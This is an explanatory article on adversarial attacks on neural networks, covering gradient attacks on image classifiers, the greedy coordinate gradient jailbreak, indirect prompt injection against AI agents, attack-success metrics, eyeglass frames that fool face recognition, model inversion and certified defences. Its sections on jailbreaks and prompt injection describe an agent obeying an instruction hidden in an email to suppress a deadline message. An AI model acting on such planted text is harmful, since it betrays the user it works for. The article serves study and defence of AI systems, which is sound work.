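# Adversarial attacks on neural networks: from Carnegie Mellon research to commercial AI security

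## What is an adversarial attack on a neural network?

An adversarial attack on a neural network is an attempt to make the network fail by choosing its input. The input may be a photograph with slightly altered pixels, which an image-recognition program labels wrongly. It may also be a message to a chatbot, worded to get an answer that the developer trained the chatbot to withhold. The attacker does not need to break into a computer or change any code, because the network's ordinary calculation on that input produces a result that its owner or users did not want.

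The study of such attacks is called adversarial machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to terminology from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reports more than 11,000 papers on the subject on a single preprint server between 2021 and July 2024. The field also covers poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the training data, and the theft of private data from a finished model. In the narrower and more common sense, an adversarial attack targets a model that is already trained and in use.

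### Classifiers and language models

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights, sometimes billions of them. A classifier is a network that takes an input, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of labels. To train the network, the developer runs labelled examples through it and measures the error with a loss, a number that is small when the right label gets a high probability. A common choice is the negative logarithm of that probability. For a picture of a pig, the loss is about 0.1 if the network gives "pig" a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the probability is 0.01. For each weight, the gradient gives how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The developer's software moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many examples.

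The same calculus can be applied to the input. With the weights held fixed, an attacker can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel, which shows how to change that pixel to increase the loss. Most attacks on image classifiers use this calculation. High test accuracy offers little protection, because it measures only how often the network is right on a sample of typical inputs. Mądry and Kolter point out in *Adversarial Robustness* that the inputs a network receives in use do not come from the distribution that produced its training data, and an attacker looks for the worst of them.

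A language model is, mathematically, a classifier whose labels are tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, write it as p(x_{n+1} | x_{1:n}), the probability of the next token given the n tokens so far. The software picks a token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so the probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A chatbot application places the user's message inside a longer text that starts with the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and ends where the assistant's reply should begin, and the model continues from there.

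Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in huge amounts of internet text, a good deal of it objectionable. They then fine-tune it on sample replies written by people. Next, people compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer adjusts the language model towards replies that score well. After this, the most probable response to a request for bomb-making instructions is a refusal. But a refusal is only likely, not guaranteed, and the model retains most of what it learned in the first stage. If an attacker finds a text that makes the model more likely to begin by agreeing than by refusing, the rest of the forbidden answer tends to follow. The greedy coordinate gradient attack of Zou and colleagues automates the search for such texts. The search is harder than with images, because an attacker can change a pixel value by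 a tiny fraction but can only replace a token with a different token.

### The altered image, the jailbreak and the planted instruction

People often use one name for three rather different attacks, and the differences matter for who suffers and who can do something about it.

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a model gives a wrong or forbidden output. Images were the original case, and researchers usually require the alteration to an image to be small. They set a perturbation budget, which is the largest change the attacker may make, measured by a norm that must be specified. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the two images, and ℓ0 counts how many values changed. Some attacks change the object in front of the camera instead of the digital image; Vassilev and colleagues describe black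 and white stickers on road signs that misled a sign classifier.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. The attacker is a user, who types the input into the developer's own interface. The input's length hardly matters, and it can run to pages, because it doesn't have to pass for an innocent message.

In indirect prompt injection, a third party attacks a user by planting instructions in material that a model reads while working for that user. The typical target is an AI agent, a language model that can use tools such as email, code or a browser to carry out tasks. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, give an everyday example. A user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. One message in the inbox, disguised as marketing, contains an instruction to mark another message,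 about a critical deadline, as read and leave it out of the summary. The agent complies, and the user misses the deadline. Vassilev and colleagues attribute the weakness to the way a language model receives its instructions and its data through the same channel, as one run of text. They compare it to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database executes commands typed into a form field.

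In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish jailbreaks, in which the attacker defies the model designer's intent, from prompt injections, in which the attacker defies the user's. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which reports on a public attack contest, uses "prompt injection" more loosely, applying it to all 1.8 million entries, including those that participants typed directly into the chat.

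### What a threat model states

A claim that a system is secure or broken is incomplete without a threat model, which describes the attacker's goals, knowledge, and capabilities.

An attacker may want one particular wrong output (a targeted attack) or any wrong output (an untargeted attack). Vassilev and colleagues classify goals more broadly, by whether the attacker damages the system's availability, the integrity of its outputs, or the privacy of its data. For generative models, they add misuse, which means getting around the owner's limits on outputs.

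Attacks differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. With white-box access, the attacker can read the model's weights and compute gradients. With black-box access, the attacker can only send queries and see the outputs. Nasr and colleagues further distinguish services that return the model's probabilities along with the text from those that return only the text. Grey-box access covers anything between white-box and black-box. Closed models are less protected than they might seem, because attacks transfer, meaning that an attack built on one model often works on another. An attacker can therefore use the gradients of a public model to build an attack, then try it on a closed one. A universal attack is a single perturbation or piece of text that works on many different inputs or requests, so the attacker doesn't have to build a new one each time.

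For attacks on images, the budget limits the size of the change, while for attacks in text it more often limits queries or computing time. Nasr and colleagues deliberately leave computing power almost unrestricted because they want to know whether a defence works at all, and they don't count it as working if an attacker can break it with a day's work on a rented cluster of processors.

In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows which defence is in place and designs the attack to defeat it. Security researchers have assumed an informed opponent since Auguste Kerckhoffs set out the principle for military ciphers in 1883, and the assumption applies to every kind of defence. In adversarial training, developers train a model on attacks, ideally generating new ones as training proceeds. A guardrail is a separate filter that checks a model's inputs, outputs or actions. Certified robustness offers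 a stronger kind of assurance, a mathematical guarantee that no change within a stated budget alters the output, but it holds only for that budget and norm. Red teaming tests any of these defences by attacking a system with its owner's consent.

The contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran shows how many conditions a threat model sets. Attackers controlled a fixed portion of one outside source, such as an email or a web page. They could read the whole conversation up to that point, knew the exact action they had to provoke, and had one turn to provoke it. Real attackers seldom know so much, so Dziemian and colleagues call their success rates an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn. That seems right as far as the attackers' knowledge is concerned, but too strong when it comes to skill, because the rates are averages that include beginners' failed attempts, and a practised attacker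 may do much better.

### How to read an attack success rate

The attack success rate is the share of attempts, sessions or target behaviours in which an attack succeeds. The rate depends heavily on which of these is counted.

An attack that rarely succeeds on one attempt can still be likely to succeed over many. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant of 13 models, to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If attempts were independent, each with the same chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)^n. That would be about 39% for 100 attempts at p = 0.5%, and about 59% for ten attempts at p = 8.5%. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) works through a case in which a 1% chance per attempt becomes 98% over 392 attempts.

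Real attempts are not independent, and the error can go either way. Some targets are simply harder than others. Suppose the average rate over 200 forbidden requests is 0.5%. If every request has that same chance, a hundred attempts at each will break about 79 of them. If one request always works and the other 199 never do, the average is identical, and a hundred attempts at each will break one. The contest data lean some way towards the uneven case. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 across 37 target behaviours; spread evenly and independently at 0.5%, those attempts should have broken about 30 behaviours, and in fact they broke 13. (The even spread is an idealisation, since participants chose their own targets.)

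Attackers also learn, which has the opposite effect. Dziemian and colleagues found a family of 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked on 21 behaviours and nine models, and they report that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. When they reran attacks that had already succeeded, at least half succeeded again on the Claude and GPT models. An attacker who has found one working text therefore no longer faces odds of one in 200. The formula is useful for showing that a low success rate is not reassuring by itself, but it is a poor way to predict what a given attacker will achieve.

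An attack's measured success rate also depends on what is counted. In the contest behind *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, more than 62,000 of roughly 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%. The rate was 12.7% when measured by session, meaning a participant's whole interaction with a model. Measured by behaviour, it was 100%, because participants elicited every tested behaviour from every model at least once. These rates all describe the same contest, so one company's rate per attempt can't be meaningfully compared with a rival's rate per behaviour.

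This mistake also appears in published research. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a paper that reported an 89% success rate for its own method and 31% for the greedy coordinate gradient attack. The paper counted the best of 392 tries at each request for its own method, but only a single try for the other. To measure the effect of repetition alone, Chouldechova and colleagues sent harmful requests without any jailbreak to the chat model Llama 2 7B. They increased the randomness of its output and took 50 samples per request. At least one sample counted as a success for 83% of the requests. Most of the elaborate jailbreaks in an earlier survey had scored below 60% on that model, though under a somewhat different judge.

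Another program, called the judge, usually determines whether an answer is really harmful, and its mistakes are a further source of error. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which attacks succeed against two systems equally often, 50% of the time. A judge that is 80% accurate on each system reports a rate of 60% for one and 46% for the other. Some test sets also include requests that there is no need to refuse, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps.

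### Dates and people

Researchers had evaded spam filters with doctored messages by 2004, but the modern subject dates from 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues and, independently, Battista Biggio and colleagues used gradients to construct adversarial examples. In 2016 Mahmood Sharif, Lujo Bauer of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues printed eyeglass frames that made face-recognition systems miss the wearer or mistake them for someone else. Zico Kolter, also of Carnegie Mellon, taught a 2018 tutorial on robustness with Aleksander Mądry, and in 2019 he published a widely used method of certified robustness with Jeremy Cohen and Elan Rosenfeld. In 2023 Andy Zou, then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, worked with Kolter, their colleague Matt Fredrikson and others to automate the search for jailbreaks. Zou, Kolter and Fredrikson later founded Gray Swan, which sells AI security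 and was running public attack contests by March 2025. Its contest on indirect prompt injection has since become recurring, with rounds through August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the developer Reflection.

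## Why can a tiny change to an input change a network's answer?

Two groups published gradient attacks in 2013. Biggio's group worked on the security of spam and malware filters, while Szegedy's wanted to know what deep image classifiers had learned.

### Malware files and ostriches

According to *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, the idea was spreading by 2013 that nonlinear classifiers might be harder to evade than the linear ones used to filter spam. Biggio, Corona and colleagues tested this in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017), which first appeared in 2013. Their classifiers compute a score g(x), which is positive for malicious files and negative for legitimate ones. The attacker starts from a malicious file x⁰ and uses gradient descent to look for the lowest-scoring x within a distance d_max of x⁰. Each small step changes the input in the direction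 that lowers g, and if a step goes beyond d_max, the attacker moves back to the edge of the allowed region.

Researchers tested the attack on classifiers that detect malicious PDF files. The classifiers counted how often certain keywords occurred in a file, and the attacker could only add keywords, since removing them tends to corrupt the file. When a linear classifier was set to flag 0.5% of harmless files, adding five to ten keywords got almost every malicious file past it. The attack worked nearly as well when the attacker developed it on a copy of the classifier, trained on 100 files that the original had labeled.

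Neural networks at first looked much more resistant because their score was almost flat far from the decision boundary, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stopped after a few steps. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that drew the search towards typical legitimate files, many more malicious files evaded detection. Near-zero gradients also made several later defences for image classifiers look stronger than they were.

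Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change r that makes a classifier f give an image x a chosen wrong label l:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel value between 0 and 1.

The condition on the label is hard to handle directly, so they minimised c|r| + loss(x + r, l) instead. The first term penalises large changes, the second favours the wrong label l, and c sets the balance between them. They found an adversarial example for every network they studied and every image they tried. AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled several unrelated photographs "ostrich" after an average change of about 0.0065 per pixel value, which is less than two steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale.

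Random noise is much less effective than alterations designed to fool a network. On handwritten digits, designed alterations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a small network's accuracy to zero, while the network still classified half of the digits correctly under random noise about 16 times larger. Szegedy and colleagues also split the digit images into two halves and trained a network on each. Alterations designed for one network fooled the other only 5.9% of the time. When scaled up to a standard deviation of 0.1, they fooled it 43% of the time, compared with 2.7% for random noise of that size.

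Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples are extremely rare but densely scattered, like the rational numbers among the reals. Almost every image would then have one close by, but a test set would hardly ever contain one. This would explain why networks with high test accuracy can still have adversarial examples. It doesn't explain why an example made for one network can also fool another, because two networks trained on different images have no obvious reason to share the same rare points.

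### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed a simpler account in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). It starts from a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds the results to give a score w·x. Adding a change η to the input changes the score by w·η, the sum of the products wᵢηᵢ. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, each ηᵢ can be anything between −ε and ε. Each product is largest when ηᵢ is ε for a positive weight and −ε for a negative one, which gives η = ε·sign(w). The score then rises by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or εmn for n weights of average absolute value m.

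Suppose a model's score depends on 1,000 input coordinates, each with a weight of size 0.1. Changing one coordinate by 0.01 shifts the score by only 0.001, but changing them all so that they push the score in the same direction shifts it by 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1.0. If the model converts scores to probabilities with the usual logistic function, a shift from +0.5 to −0.5 turns a 62% "yes" into a 62% "no". Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by only about 0.03. A classifier can therefore withstand random noise but fail against an attack no larger than that noise. A colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, so the change per value can be even smaller, although larger models tend to have smaller weights, which offsets some of the effect.

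A deep network isn't linear, but over a short distance a straight line approximates its loss J:

J(θ, x + η, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + η·∇ₓJ(θ, x, y),

where θ stands for the network's weights, y for the correct label and ∇ₓJ for the gradient with respect to the input. The gradient now has the role that w had in the linear model, so the most damaging change is

η = ε·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

This is the fast gradient sign method, which needs one gradient calculation and one step. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits with ε = 0.25, where pixel values range from 0 to 1. It raised the error rate of a shallow linear classifier to 99.9% and that of a deeper network to 89.4%. The deeper network was, on average, 97.6% confident in its wrong answers. A change of 0.25 is visible, but people can still read the digits.

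### Training against the worst case

The fast gradient sign method assumes that the gradient stays the same along the whole step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) instead takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α·sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y))).

Here xᵗ is the altered image after t steps, L is the loss and α is the step size. Π is the projection, which clips any pixel value more than ε from the original back to that limit. The search usually begins at a random point within the budget.

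Researchers had used such repeated steps before, but Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made them the basis of both testing and training. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of a handful of images. The searches ended at different points, but with very similar losses and no outliers. From these results, they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD, though they acknowledged that isolated points with higher losses might exist.

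Their training objective is

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here S is the set of changes δ that the budget allows, and the inner maximum is the loss on the most damaging of them. E averages this worst-case loss over labelled examples (x, y), and the outer minimum means choosing the weights θ that make this average as small as possible. In practice, the developer runs PGD on each batch of training images and then takes an ordinary training step on the altered images. Danskin's theorem shows that this step reduces the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the inner search finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for neural networks, but the loss fell steadily in the experiments.

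Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained a network on examples from their one-step method, which cut its error on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. The real improvement was probably much smaller. Mądry and colleagues found that when the budget is large, a network trained this way adapts to the narrow set of changes the one-step method produces and has no resistance to PGD.

Networks trained against PGD did better. On handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.3, accuracy was 89.3% under the strongest attack in the study. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, it was 45.8% with a budget of 8/255. The CIFAR-10 network scored 87.3% on unaltered images, compared with 95.2% for an ordinarily trained network of the same design. It scored 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method, so testing with that attack alone would have overstated its robustness by about ten points.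 Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit, because a better attack can lower it. Very small networks trained against PGD failed to learn and gave every image the same label.

### The Carlini-Wagner attack

PGD takes the budget as given and looks for the highest loss. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, took the wrong label as given and looked for the smallest change that produces it, as Szegedy and colleagues had done. For a target label t, they solve

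minimise ‖δ‖ₚ + c·f(x + δ), with every pixel value between 0 and 1, where

f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ ).

The term ‖δ‖ₚ is the size of the change in the chosen norm. Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit for label i, the raw score that the softmax, the network's last step, converts into a probability. The difference inside f is positive while any other label has a higher logit than t, and zero when t ties with the highest of them. A tie is enough for the attacker when κ = 0, while a larger κ requires t to lead by κ, which makes the network's mistake more confident. The constant c sets the weight given to f relative to the size of the change, and a binary search finds the smallest c for which the attack succeeds. To keep each pixel between 0 and 1, Carlini and Wagner write it as ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1), which stays in that range for any wᵢ, and optimize over w.

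Working from the logits helped greatly against defensive distillation, a defence that had reportedly cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The defender trains one network, then trains a second on the first one's output probabilities instead of the original labels, dividing the logits by a constant during training. Carlini and Wagner showed in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016) that this makes the finished network's logits very large. The softmax then returns probabilities so close to 0 or 1 that almost no gradient passes through it, as with the flat scores in Biggio's malware detectors. When they scaled the logits back down and made two other small changes to a standard attack, it succeeded on 96.4% of images, while the attack built on f succeeded on 100%.

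### Linearity, dimension or fragile features?

There is good evidence for the linear explanation. Goodfellow and colleagues found that as an attacker keeps going in the same direction, the wrong label persists over a wide range of ε, which would not happen if adversarial examples were isolated points. They also found that when a deep network and a shallow linear classifier both got an adversarial example wrong, they gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. Carlini and Wagner later found that the target label's logit rises almost in a straight line as an image is moved toward its adversarial version. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation as generally accepted but argued for a different one.

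*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) challenges the central assumption of the linear explanation. Many networks are exactly linear within small regions of the input space and change slope at the borders between regions. Read strictly, the linear explanation requires an image and its adversarial version to lie in the same region. In the paper's experiments, they lay in different regions, and the line between them crossed more borders than a line in a random direction. This refutes the strict reading, but perhaps little else, because the network's output can still be nearly linear along a line that crosses many regions, as Carlini and Wagner's measurements suggest it is. A bigger gap is that the linear explanation takes the weights as given and doesn't explain why training produces weights that make the network so fragile.

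Other theories appeal to the geometry of spaces with many dimensions. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs, and each of an input's 3,072 values (as many as a CIFAR-10 picture has) follows an independent bell curve with standard deviation 1. A theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that at least half of all inputs lie within a distance of 2.33 of a misclassified input, however the mistakes are arranged. That distance is small, since a typical input is about 55 from the centre. Photographs don't follow independent bell curves, though, and adversarial training makes networks considerably more robust without reducing the number of dimensions. Having many dimensions can easily make a network fragile, but it can't be the whole explanation when the allowed changes are small.

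In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attributed much of this sensitivity to the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, so that it tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image. Some features are useful but not robust. They predict the label in ordinary images, but a tiny change can reverse them. Ordinary training rewards whatever predicts the label, so a network will use these features too, including ones that people can't see.

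To test this, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. They picked a target label for each CIFAR-10 training image, altered the image slightly until a standard network gave it that label, and then relabelled the altered image with the target. An image that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered images with their true labels.

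When the targets were chosen at random, the new network was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for training on the original data. In a harder version, every class had one fixed wrong label (all dogs were labeled "cat", for example), so the visible features consistently pointed to the wrong answer. Accuracy was still 43.7%. On a subset of ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, accuracy was 87.9% with random targets and 64.4% with fixed ones. The new network must have learned something true about cats from alterations that people can hardly see.

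They also did the reverse, constructing images that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on those images produced a fairly robust classifier. This account is also consistent with adversarial examples transferring between networks, since networks trained on similar data are likely to learn the same fragile features. Among five network designs, those that learned more from the relabelled images were also fooled more often by the original network's adversarial examples.

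Two researchers who replied to the paper limited this conclusion. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer and that teach a new network nothing useful, so at least some are quirks of one network. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and claim only that fragile features are one cause, possibly among others. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps the distinction and calls the quirks "adversarial bugs". Gabriel Goh showed that in the random-target version, the alterations leak a little information about robust features, which explains some of the accuracy. Leakage can hardly explain the 43.7% in the fixed-target version, because the robust features there point to the wrong class.

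The relabelling experiment is hard to explain without fragile features, since neither linearity nor high dimension implies that a new network would learn anything from the alterations. The linear argument still best explains why the alterations can be so small.

### Why published defences kept failing

Defensive distillation was one of many defences that did well in their inventors' tests and then failed. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner evaded ten proposed methods for detecting adversarial examples, as *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and circumvented seven.

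Those seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which make it hard for an attacker to compute a useful gradient but do not remove the adversarial examples. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three ways a defence can do this. It may include a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding the pixel values. It may alter the image or the network at random, so that the gradient differs each time. Or it may pass the input through a network repeatedly, until the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control. An attacker who knows the defence can work around each obstacle, for instance by replacing the rounding step with a smooth approximation or by averaging the gradient over many random draws.

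After that, researchers proposing a defence were expected to test it with adaptive attacks themselves. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences that had been tested this way and published at leading conferences, and broke all of them. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated and must be tailored to each defence. They chose which defences to examine, so their result doesn't estimate how often defences fail in general. The earlier result of seven out of nine comes closer to such an estimate, because it covers a single conference's accepted defences.

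### Robust accuracy in 2026

Adversarial training has held up better than other defenses. Researchers usually compare models trained this way on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests them with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 models on the leaderboard's main CIFAR-10 list, published between 2018 and 2024. On that list, an attack can change each pixel value by up to 8/255, or about 3% of the brightness range.

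*Auto-ART* (2026) evaluates ten of the listed models and reports a robust accuracy of 70.69% for the best of them, which it describes as the state of the art. That model dates from 2023 and the list has later entries, so the top score may be higher. The 70.69% is about 25 points above the 45.8% of 2017, and the real gain is probably a little larger because AutoAttack is a tougher test than the PGD attack used then. An attacker who may change each pixel value by 3% can still cause a mistake on about three in ten pictures, even though the pictures are very small and have only ten possible labels.

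Accuracy falls sharply as the attack's budget grows. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports AutoAttack results for a small network trained with PGD. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 46.95% at 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255, close to the 10% expected from guessing. With 100 classes instead of ten, its accuracy at 8/255 was 23.78%.

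Adversarial training also has drawbacks that a leaderboard for small images doesn't measure. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, it scales poorly to large models, gives little protection against kinds of change left out of training, and lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. For current commercial models that accept both images and text, the paper finds no defence, certified or otherwise, that combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness to the relevant attacks.

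## What did Carnegie Mellon researchers contribute before chatbots?

Before 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon mostly attacked and defended image classifiers and other fairly small models. Lujo Bauer's group made adversarial examples that a person could wear on their face. Matt Fredrikson used similar calculus to extract private data from trained models, and Zico Kolter's group looked for defences that could be proved to work.

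### Eyeglass frames that fool face recognition

An attacker who edits a digital image can set every pixel exactly, but someone standing in front of a camera can change only her appearance, and the resulting image also depends on the lighting, her pose and the camera. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues altered whole faces in digital photographs, and every attempt succeeded with an average change of only 1.7 per pixel. But printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel, so a change that small would have been lost.

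They therefore made large changes to a small area, a pair of eyeglass frames covering about 6.5% of the image. The attacker needs one colouring r of the frames that works across a whole set X of photographs of her face. To be taken for a target person t, she solves

minimise over r: Σ loss(f(x + r), t) + κ₁·TV(r) + κ₂·NPS(r), summing the loss over every photograph x in X.

Here f is the face-recognition network. To evade recognition, the attacker instead maximises the loss for her own name. TV, the total variation, measures how abruptly the colours change from one pixel to the next:

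TV(r) = Σ √((rᵢ,ⱼ − rᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (rᵢ,ⱼ − rᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)²).

A low value means a smooth pattern, which looks more natural and which a camera captures more reliably. NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours that the printer can't produce. For each pixel, the software multiplies together the distances between its colour and 30 printable colours, so the product is close to zero if the pixel nearly matches any of those colours. The score is the sum of these products over all pixels. The constants κ₁ and κ₂ set how much weight smoothness and printability get relative to the main goal. At each step of the search, the software also moves the frames by up to three pixels and turns them by up to four degrees, because real glasses shift on the nose.

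Sharif and colleagues printed the frames on glossy paper, at about 22 cents a pair, and stuck them onto real glasses. Three of the four researchers wore them to attack two face-recognition networks, one trained on ten people and one on 143, including the three wearers in both cases. Each rate below is a share of the 30 to 50 photographs from one session. The last column counts an impersonation only if the network's confidence passed a threshold (0.85 for the smaller network, 0.90 for the larger) that an operator might set to reject doubtful matches.

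| Network | Wearer | Evaded recognition | Target | Impersonated target | Passed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | A, man, 41 | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 87.9% | 48.5% |
| 10 people | B, woman, 24 | 97.2% | Wearer C | 88.0% | 75.0% |
| 10 people | C, man, 24 | 80.0% | Clive Owen | 16.1% | 0% |
| 143 people | A | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | B | 100% | Colin Powell | 16.2% | 0% |
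| 143 people | C | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

Evading recognition was much easier than impersonating a chosen person, because any misidentification counts as success. Impersonation depended heavily on the pair of faces, and two of the six attempts never passed the threshold. Wearer C couldn't fool the smaller network with the standard frames and needed a larger pair covering 10% of the image. Sharif and colleagues suspect this was because, of the ten people the network was trained to recognize, only he wore glasses in the training photographs.

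The percentages are less precise than they look. Photographs from one session resemble each other closely, so 40 successes in a row amount to far fewer than 40 independent tests. The wearers stood at a fixed distance with neutral expressions, in a room without outside windows. This setup is a fair model of a camera inside an office building but a poor model of one in the street. The researchers also did not ask bystanders whether the brightly patterned frames looked suspicious. In a 2019 follow-up, *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues claimed to have made frames that were more robust and less conspicuous.

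These attacks all assumed white-box access. In the 2016 paper, the researchers also attacked Face++, a commercial service that returned only the three most likely names and their scores. They trained it on ten people and edited eyeglass frames onto digital photographs. All four impersonations they attempted succeeded in each of three runs, after an average of 25 to 134 queries. They didn't print the frames, so the result doesn't show whether the attack would have worked on a commercial system in front of a real camera.

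### Recovering a face from a model

A year earlier, Fredrikson and two co-authors at other universities, Jha and Ristenpart, had used gradients for a different purpose. In *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, the attacker knows a person's name, has access to a face-recognition model trained on that person's photographs, and wants to find out what the person looks like.

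Model inversion, as they call this, starts from a blank image x₀. The attacker defines a cost

c(x) = 1 − f̃ₙₐₘₑ(x),

where f̃ₙₐₘₑ(x) is the model's confidence that image x shows the named person. She then repeats the step

xᵢ = Process(xᵢ₋₁ − λ·∇c(xᵢ₋₁)),

which moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the confidence. Process is an optional clean-up, such as removing noise, and λ is the step size. The search ends when the confidence stops improving or after 5,000 steps.

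Model inversion uses a calculation close to that of a targeted adversarial example, but its aim is almost the reverse. The attacker has no original picture to stay close to and wants an image that the model labels correctly. The attack also has a different victim, someone whose photographs were in the training data and who may never use the system.

Adversarial examples show that almost invisible noise can raise a model's confidence, so it is not obvious why raising it should produce a face. The type of model probably explains this. Softmax regression, the simplest model in the study, has no hidden layers and gives each name a single weight per pixel. Training builds those weights by adding and subtracting training photographs, so a step along the gradient from a blank image produces something like a blend of the person's pictures. In a deeper network, the link between weights and photographs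 is much less direct.

Fredrikson and colleagues trained three models on black-and-white photographs of 40 people, then asked paid online workers to match each face reconstructed from a model to one of five photographs or answer that the person wasn't there. For softmax regression, workers were right 75% of the time overall, and when the person was among the five, a majority of workers picked the right photograph in up to 87% of cases. Random guessing among the six answers would be right about 17% of the time. The other two models, neural networks with hidden layers, produced blurrier images and lower scores, but workers still did at least twice as well as guessing. Picking a face out of five is easier than recognising a stranger, so the test shows that the reconstructions carried information about the people photographed, but not that they would pass for photographs.

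The main attack needs gradients, and therefore white-box access. An attacker who sees only confidence scores can estimate the gradient by slightly changing the pixels one at a time. Each image has 10,304 pixels, so one step takes about 20,000 queries. This method took about a minute per face on softmax regression, but would have taken 50 to 80 days on the other two models. Rounding the scores to the nearest 0.05 prevented a recognisable reconstruction, though Fredrikson and colleagues noted that they hadn't tested whether an attacker could adapt to the rounding.

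In addition to their work on faces, they attacked a published decision tree, a model made of yes-or-no questions. A user of a commercial service had trained it on a survey about steak and risk-taking. They used a respondent's other answers and the number of people on each branch to infer who had admitted to cheating on a partner. The attack identified 21% of those people and wrongly identified no one. On a larger survey about marriage, it found only 0.7% of the people who had answered yes to a sensitive question about pornographic films, again with no false identifications.

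For several years it was doubtful whether model inversion threatened modern networks. In *The Secret Revealer*, Jia judged that earlier attacks had not produced convincing images even from simple neural networks, and reported high success on deep networks with a new "generative" attack. The 2015 method has since become a standard test. Dreadnode's *Model Inversion*, a documentation page for commercial red-teaming software, lists it by name, along with a variant that needs far fewer queries.

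### Proving that no attack exists

Kolter's group wanted to escape the cycle in which researchers published defences and others broke them. Projected gradient descent may miss the worst altered image, so it can underestimate the worst-case loss but never overestimate it. Proving that a network is robust requires an estimate that is never too low. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) showed how to compute one.

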